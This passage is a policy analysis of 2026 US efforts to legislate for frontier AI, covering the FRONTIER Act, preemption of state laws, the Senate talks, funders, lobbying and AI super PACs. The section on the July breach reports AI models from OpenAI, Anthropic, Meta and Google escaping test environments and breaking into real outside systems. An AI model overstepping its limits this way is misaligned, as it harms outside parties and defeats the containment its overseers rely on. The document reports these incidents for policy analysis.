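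Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November the first policy response to the scandal. The rule's main provisions, as McGuire describes them, are ordinary licensing requirements and limits on renting. Officials who wanted to act quickly after the revelations used the powers they already had. This suggests that the smuggling cases changed more minds about whether to act, while the researchers had more influence on what Congress did. No legislator has publicly said which of the two decided their vote.

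## The 2026 campaign for a federal frontier AI law

In 2026, Congress made more progress on legislation for AI chips than on legislation for the companies that train frontier models. House members released a draft law for those companies in June and introduced a stricter version in July, while senators negotiated a separate bill. None of these had become law by early December. Much of the argument was about whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. California, New York and Illinois already had frontier AI laws, and some groups that had helped pass them did not want a federal law to replace them.

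### The June draft

The White House began to change its approach before Congress did. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it was exceptionally good at cyberattacks. Until then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed national security concerns about AI and tried to preempt state safety laws. In early June the president signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

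On 4 June, days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined four colleagues in releasing a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Sponsors circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill.

The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, as California's SB 53 does, and to hire a licensed auditor, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office. These auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), would have checked both whether the framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that the draft built on an audit requirement in the Illinois bill and called for audits twice a year.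 The draft would also have protected whistleblowers and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have licensed the auditors. Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious incident, as in California.

In exchange, states could not have regulated the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use and deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would displace. According to the document, the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, but the draft itself did not distinguish this from preemption.

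Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a ceiling on state AI laws instead of a floor. ARI had started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts that week, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, considered the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

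### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which revised the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Two upper tiers, set by revenue and AI spending |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditor for every large developer | Yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed assessor for very large ones |
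| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| State laws displaced | Those aimed at AI development, for three years | Those on three subjects, with no end date in the summary |
| Whistleblowers | Protected against retaliation | No provision in the summary |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on any new frontier model it deploys. A "large" developer is one that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

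A company with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending would therefore count as large, although it would escape most of SB 53. But a company with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. If it kept its model for internal research, it would owe the government little more than incident reports. This gap is serious because such a model could be very attractive to a foreign spy. The official in charge could not close it by regulation, because the bill lets the official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

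The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise, but the FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements, after taking public comments. Advocates who want a minimum security level for model weights could ask for it in those comments.

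An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to unredacted material and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their precautions were good enough. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less chance to soften the findings. The IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the IVO a good reason to report problems even though the developer pays it.

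A model is "good enough" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $30 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if the benefits went mostly to the developer and its customers. Nobody can estimate either figure reliably, and the bill leaves each IVO to propose its own methods for the Under Secretary's approval.

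The rules on theft are much stricter than California's. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer that missed the 72-hour deadline by 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

The largest addition to the June draft is an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. A developer that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million a day. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, still calls it "a visibility bill at heart". That description is fair, since most of the bill's provisions give the government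 information rather than control.

### A narrower preemption clause

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, though the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how people use AI. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas.

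The clause would displace fewer laws than the June draft, but perhaps for much longer, since the summary mentions no expiry date. It could also leave a gap, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, and IVO assessments could start even later. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready, which seems an easy request to grant.

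Lori Trahan's office collected reactions to the bill in *What They're Saying*. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws in it. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft. The office chose the quotes, so they are poor evidence of what most advocates thought.

The same release is better evidence of influence, because it credits seven weeks of stakeholder feedback with narrowing the preemption clause and sharpening the audit and reporting provisions. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI had publicly objected to preemption at the start of those seven weeks, and the clause then changed in the direction they wanted. But the release doesn't say whose feedback mattered, and companies could comment too. ARI also got only part of what it asked for, because it had opposed any preemption of state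 laws.

### The July breach and what legislators asked for next

The bill came out the same week as news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. A statement in the press release from Lori Trahan's office called this the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta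 also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported similar cases at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Before July, the House proposals dealt mainly with disclosure and audits. Some legislators then wanted rules for containing models and shutting them down. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act in an emergency.

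This bill would clash with the FRONTIER Act, which gives the emergency power to the Commerce Department and bars any other federal body from restricting a frontier model on the same grounds. If Congress wanted both bills, it would have to choose which department was in charge. Commerce has CAISI's technical staff, while Homeland Security has CISA, which has lost many of its technical staff.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, tried to add containment language to the bill. Kelley reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Subramanyam also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

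The July text would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach, because it counts "loss of control" as an incident that a developer must report. But its list of what a framework must cover omits isolating a model during tests, and the item on cybersecurity deals only with protecting the weights.

### The letter from 20 organisations

By September the Senate was working on its own bill. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They demanded that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, that independent evaluations of advanced models be compulsory, and that federal law set minimum standards while letting states add stricter rules.

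The signatories included the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. Some had worked on state laws that they had reason to defend. Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53, and Alex Bores, who signed as an individual, had co-written New York's RAISE Act.

Advocates cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons to act, and argued that companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go. OpenAI limited what investigators of the Hugging Face breach could examine, which supports that point.

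The signatories called their demands "the minimum threshold" for a federal framework. The FRONTIER Act meets that threshold only in part.

| Demand | What the FRONTIER Act offers |
|---|---|
| Binding standards set by government | Minimum requirements for frameworks, but developers choose their own risk thresholds |
| Compulsory independent evaluation | Yes for large developers, but no need to pass an evaluation before release or internal use |
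| States free to go further | No, in three areas |

Read literally, the letter commits Encode to opposing a bill that its general counsel had called a step in the right direction. This is probably just bargaining, since advocates can praise the sponsors to keep them engaged and still hold out for more.

The letter is vague about the standards and names no security level, agency or penalty. This presumably helped groups with very different politics to sign it, but it left Senate staff with little to copy into a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had developed a fuller design in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It proposed that the government supply independent evaluations at first, because a private market for them does not yet exist, and hand the work to approved private firms as that market develops.

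### What employees and Amodei asked for

Seven weeks earlier, on 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees had made a different request. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems taking over the work of building better AI systems. They know more than outsiders about how quickly that is happening, but their letter gave senators even less legislative text than the September letter did.

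Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a slowdown and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

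Amodei and the 20 organisations agree that outside testing should be compulsory. He is more specific about when the government should intervene, since it could stop a risky training run before there was a model to evaluate. The proposed wait also directly addresses the employees' concern, because it would give people time to study a new model before it starts speeding up research.

### One national rulebook

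The argument for preemption is that developers sell the same model throughout the country. OpenAI objected to state-by-state rules in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A catastrophe could also cross state borders, and a federal department has access to intelligence about foreign attackers that a state emergency office lacks.

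State frontier AI laws are fairly similar so far because New York and Illinois largely followed California. Where reporting deadlines differ, a company can meet the shortest one everywhere. Compliance would cost much more if states adopted conflicting requirements, such as incompatible technical standards for storing model weights.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes states as laboratories that have tried several approaches to frontier AI. If a federal law stops those trials, Congress loses a source of evidence about what works. The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 on most of the subjects it covers, so the dispute is mainly about future rules. Supporters of preemption have to assume that Congress or the Under Secretary will keep the federal rules up to date, and the lapse of the chemical security programme is a reason to doubt that.

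As a compromise, federal law could override a state duty only where an equivalent federal duty is in force, and let states keep stricter ones. Companies would not get the single set of rules they want, but would avoid filing duplicate paperwork.

### The Senate talks stall

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led the negotiations. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) called their planned bill the most likely route to legislation that year, but reported on 11 September that negotiators disagreed about how far it should go.

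Three days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on the draft. Under the draft, AI companies would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The government could block unsafe models, and federal law would override state AI laws. The report came out two days before the letter from the 20 organisations, so the letter cannot have caused the draft's strong provisions. The override of state laws was also the opposite of what the signatories wanted.

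The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz expressed frustration, saying there was still no bipartisan agreement and that a committee could consider a bill only in the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 House bills had reached the floor.

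| Bill | Last recorded step |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in June, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July, still with House committees in early September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Announced on 23 July |
| Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law | Approved by the House Science Committee on 25 June |
| Senate bill | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |

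The entry for the FRONTIER Act comes from LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the one for the CAISI bill from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Any bill not passed before Congress's term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Voluntary commitments instead

On the day Cruz described the deadlock, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

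The accord works much faster than a statute. Even if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act on the day it was introduced, the first compulsory audits would not have been due until July 2027. But the accord requires companies to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. A company that breaks its promise also faces no legal penalty under the accord itself, whereas the bill would allow fines of $1 million a day.

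Finding competent auditors may be difficult under either scheme. ARI thinks the private market for them doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which hosts the SL5 Task Force, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that the most important requirements, including outside audits, depended on methods that nobody had developed. The accord could help by creating demand for such methods, but it could also produce weak audits that companies later cite as proof that they don't need a law.

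In the House, 26 members founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considered it notable that seven of them were Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The announcement cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents. Moran, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, is one of the caucus's three chairs.

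The 26-member caucus plans to bring in developers, officials and independent experts to brief members after a security incident. That would give advocates regular access to legislators who don't sit on the committees that handle AI. But a caucus can't approve or block a bill, and this one includes only 6% of the House.

### Do companies back the rules that suit them?

Advocates and opponents of regulation both accuse AI companies of shaping the law for their own benefit, but they mean different things. The 20 organisations fear that companies will write weak rules and then point to them as proof of safety. OpenAI's blueprint gives some grounds for that fear, because the evaluator it describes could not block a model's release. CSIS also found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what industry already did, while stronger bills failed.

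David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). People who make this charge usually worry that leading companies will support heavy rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. A stricter law would answer the 20 organisations but could make compliance even harder for small companies to afford.

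The FRONTIER Act's tiers reasonably address the worry about small firms. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said it covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model would have no duties, and a small company that trained a frontier model would have far fewer than OpenAI.

Amodei's supporters can also reply that his plan would restrict Anthropic itself. A wait of 60 to 90 days is hardest on a company with a much stronger model ready to use. But the rule would also stop Anthropic's closest rivals from overtaking it during the wait, so the plan isn't purely a sacrifice. A company also gives up nothing by supporting a proposal until it becomes law. Better evidence would be a company's continued support for a bill after legislators added a provision that delayed one of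 its own products.

### Incidents or preparation?

Much of the FRONTIER Act's content came from state laws that advocates had spent two years promoting. The incidents can't have prompted most of the bill, because the June draft already had safety frameworks, licensed auditors, incident reports and fines of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors also had little time to redesign it after OpenAI's disclosure, since the printed bill is time-stamped 22 July, the day before its introduction.

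The breach also did not quickly win the bill new sponsors. The six members on LegiScan's list are the same six who released the June draft. The August recess may partly explain this, and members can support a bill without sponsoring it.

The incidents more clearly explain what legislators asked for next. Lieu and Moran's press release, Subramanyam's request for containment language and the new caucus all refer to the breach. Advocates had prepared for such a moment, but requests for shutdown powers and containment became prominent only after models had escaped.

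Bullock dates the change in Washington to April, which suggests that neither explanation is complete. If he is right, the announcement of what Mythos could do changed thinking at the White House before any of the July breaches, and both the advocates and the incidents had more effect because the debate had already changed.

The emergency power would be the most useful provision to investigate. The sponsors added it in the seven weeks between the June draft and the July bill. If a dated working draft from early July already contained it, the breach could not be the cause. If it first appeared on 21 or 22 July, the breach would be the more likely explanation. An advocate's memo with the same 45-day and 90-day limits, sent before the sponsors wrote the clause, would be strong evidence that advocates' preparation shaped it.

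For the Senate, the best evidence would be senators' positions before and after July. If a senator opposed binding rules in June but supported them in August, while advocates' message stayed the same, the senator was probably reacting to the incidents. So far, the public record mostly shows senators disagreeing about how far to go, and neither the breaches nor the letter resolved this.

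## Funders, fellowships and election spending

A few wealthy donors paid for much of the research that AI security advocates had ready when Congress took up frontier AI in 2026. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By the time it changed its name, it had directed more than $4 billion in grants, most of them for causes other than AI.

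Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many people in the movement think a catastrophe caused by advanced AI is among the most important things to prevent. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch CSET, the Georgetown research centre. In 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity.

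Other donors share its concerns. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds many AI safety groups, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a very large gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so two funders of advice on regulating frontier developers have had a stake in one of those companies.

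### Paying for staff in Congress

Congressional offices have small budgets and few staff with technical training. Fellowship programmes recruit experts, train them in how government works and pay them to spend about a year in an office or agency. The host office interviews candidates and chooses one. The fellow does much the same work as other staff, such as preparing questions for a hearing or commenting on a draft bill. TechCongress has placed technologists in Congress this way since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service started later, and Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for its first group of fellows.

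Brendan Bordelon of Politico made the best-known criticism of this arrangement in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He found Horizon fellows in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on congressional committees drafting AI rules. Critics told him the network was steering legislators towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, questioned the basis for the claims about long-term risk.

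Horizon replied that it doesn't tell fellows what to think and that host offices decide what they work on. That is a fair answer to the charge that fellows take orders from a donor. It doesn't address the other complaint, that an office with a free expert on catastrophic risk and none on discrimination will probably spend more time on catastrophic risk, however scrupulous the expert is.

AI companies have paid for fellows too. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were backing a group of AI fellows in the Senate, through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Objections to Horizon apply at least as strongly here, since the companies had a direct financial interest in the bills. Proving influence in either case would require tracing a clause or an amendment to a particular fellow, and office work leaves few public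 records.

### RAND's answer

The evidence of influence is stronger for RAND. Politico reported that its staff helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about 15 months later, ending any influence the grants had gained through it.

RAND discloses its philanthropic funding, and its AI reports carry a standard statement that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Any think tank would say this. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which RAND published soon after receiving the 2023 grants, is better evidence of its independence. In the study, teams of researchers planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some with only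 the internet. There was no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. A funder worried about AI and biological weapons would be unlikely to ask for that result.

But the funder's interests were still part of the reason RAND ran the experiment at all, and the same is true of much of the research on catastrophic risk. Funders can influence which questions researchers study even when the researchers are free to reach any answer.

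### Does industry really spend far more?

Defenders of the philanthropic network often reply that industry spends far more, and lobbying disclosures partly support them. Federal lobbying across all industries totaled $5.33 billion in 2025, up 15.9% from 2024, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports, based on the filings, that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026.

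Frontier developers spend less than the big technology companies, but their spending is growing quickly. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives these figures for the first half of 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
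| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent just over $1.1 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Meta spent the most of the big technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links that quarter's jump in AI company spending to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation.

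Industry does spend more if "industry" means all of big tech, lobbying on everything from taxes to privacy. The comparison is much closer for frontier AI. The founding grant for CSET, a single research centre, averaged $11 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known frontier developers, together spent $5.75 million on direct federal lobbying in six months, or about $11.5 million at a yearly rate.

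Research funding pays for reports that anyone can read and use, while lobbying money pays lobbyists to make a client's case, often in private. Lobbying disclosures also leave out much of what companies spend on influence, including advertising and election spending by their executives and investors.

### Two election networks

Election spending became a major part of AI politics in August 2025, when technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A few months later, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First Action and its allied super PACs to oppose Leading the Future. Carson is also president of the campaign group ARI.

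| | Leading the Future | Public First Action and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, chip export controls, no override of state laws |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic ($20 million, not for elections) |
| Funds the network says it raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
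| Spent on primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
| Spent on the general election by late October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

The fundraising totals are the networks' own claims, as reported in a CNBC story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, and filings can show less. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* found that Leading the Future received $75.1 million in contributions through the first quarter of 2026, two-thirds of it from corporations. The network's larger figure may include pledges or money held by affiliated groups.

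Journalists often simplified the contest to OpenAI against Anthropic. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money to Leading the Future. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave company money to Public First Action but stipulated that it could not go towards elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated another $1 million himself. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that can pay for its staff and policy work with one donation can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

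Both networks had separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates, and both chose some candidates for their records on AI. Public First's committees spent $3.5 million supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Leading the Future spent $259,000 on Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. The two networks backed one candidate in common, the Oklahoma Republican Kevin Hern.

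Ads from Public First and Leading the Future often had little to do with the policies that divided the two groups. One Public First ad praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Bores says he left because he disagreed with the ICE contract. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a Leading the Future donor. Focusing on other subjects was probably sound campaigning, because polling by Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other.

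### The Bores race

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him as a warning to other candidates, while Public First's network spent roughly $13 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries that year.

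*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total of $19 million for Bores, which covers several groups. His supporters included a union-backed super PAC and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who committed $3.5 million.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember, who won with 39% of the vote. On election night Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. He also promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

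One primary isn't enough to show whether $8 million of attack ads defeated Bores. Lasher had been expected to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Bores also had more AI money behind him than against him. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making a little-known assemblymember famous, although the extra attention might equally have raised questions about who was funding him.

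The result also doesn't show that either side wasted its money. Without Public First's help, Bores might have finished much further behind. If Leading the Future's goal was to keep an author of AI legislation out of Congress, it succeeded, but the winner did not favour light regulation.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that they could lose an election for writing an AI law without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show them that they would have help. This deterrence would matter more than the outcome in one district.

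Legislators have shown little sign so far of being deterred from proposing AI rules. A month after Bores lost, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a stricter federal bill than their June draft, and California legislators proposed tougher rules in December. Deterrence is hard to observe, though, because a legislator who quietly decides not to write a bill leaves no evidence. The OpenAI breach in July also pushed legislators toward stricter rules.

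### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help, and five who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money changes nothing, it should expect 21.5 wins out of 25 (19 + 2.5), a success rate of 86%. It can raise that rate by backing more safe candidates.

The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed after the November election to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake had won all 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 contested ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing causes. White found a broadly similar pattern for the AI super PACs, which were undefeated in races they were bound to win but mostly backed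 losers in competitive ones.

Leading the Future's choice of candidates shows how a network can build a good record by backing candidates who are already likely to win. It supported Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, both Republicans running in safe Republican districts. President Trump had already endorsed both. Fox News pointed out that both faced primary challengers, so outside money could still have been decisive. But Trump's endorsement probably mattered more than AI industry advertising in a Republican primary.

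Close races are a better place to look for an effect. In North Carolina's March primary, Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by a little more than 1,000 votes in a race headed for a recount. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) judged that the money had likely helped. This is plausible because the ads needed to win only about one extra vote for every $1,600 spent to account for the whole lead. But it is still an inference, and showing it would take an estimate of how Foushee would have done without the ads, such as a poll from before they ran or a comparison with similar areas that didn't see them.

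By late October the two networks had largely stopped taking such chances. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, their biggest bet on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

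Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the key results to voters' anger about data centres. These losses are no better evidence of the spending's effect than the wins in safe seats, because many of these candidates would have lost in such a year whoever paid for their advertising.

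AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may well be right about votes, but the money can also buy access to politicians. A safe incumbent who receives $300,000 of helpful advertising doesn't need it to win, but may still be more willing to meet the donor's lobbyist the following year, and election results can't show any such effect.

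### Judging the capture charge

Opponents of philanthropic funders, technology investors and AI companies all accuse them of capturing the groups they fund. In each case, one can ask what the funder wanted, what the group said, and whether the group would have said the same without the money.

Open Philanthropy wanted governments to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and RAND and CSET have published a great deal about such risks. Their findings look reasonably independent. Examples include RAND's biological weapons study and CSET's scepticism about chip tracking, a policy many AI safety groups supported. Without Open Philanthropy's money, CSET would probably not exist in its present form, and RAND would have studied frontier AI less. The funding seems to have greatly increased the number of people working on these questions but had little effect on their conclusions. Disclosing the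 funding lets readers take it into account, but it doesn't give groups that study discrimination the same resources.

Leading the Future's donors wanted light regulation and a national rulebook, and the network campaigned for both. The third question hardly applies, because the network is clearly not an independent research group. Its donors created it to promote views they already held. The better questions are whether it gains undue influence over the candidates it helps, and whether voters can tell who is behind its messages. Its record on the second is poor. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked the network's nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, to fake social media accounts, including one that posed as an extreme critic of AI. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

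OpenAI did worst on disclosure. In 2026 it pledged $10 million to the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition and, as of April, was its only funder. The coalition asked child safety organisations to endorse a list of fairly uncontroversial policies. Some said they hadn't known how involved OpenAI was, and at least two withdrew when they found out. Many of these organisations would have supported the policies anyway, but they objected to lending their names to a company whose products they wanted to see regulated.

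Anthropic wanted stronger rules for frontier AI, and so does Public First Action. Carson was already arguing for chip controls and against overriding state laws at ARI in 2025, before Anthropic's gift in February 2026, so he would almost certainly have taken much the same positions without it. The gift greatly increased his reach, but it also gave him a reason to be less critical of Anthropic. Since he leads both Public First Action and ARI, this could affect ARI's work too. If Congress considers a security rule that Anthropic opposes and other advocates support, such as a minimum level of protection for model weights that Anthropic doesn't yet meet, his response will be a clear test of the gift's influence.
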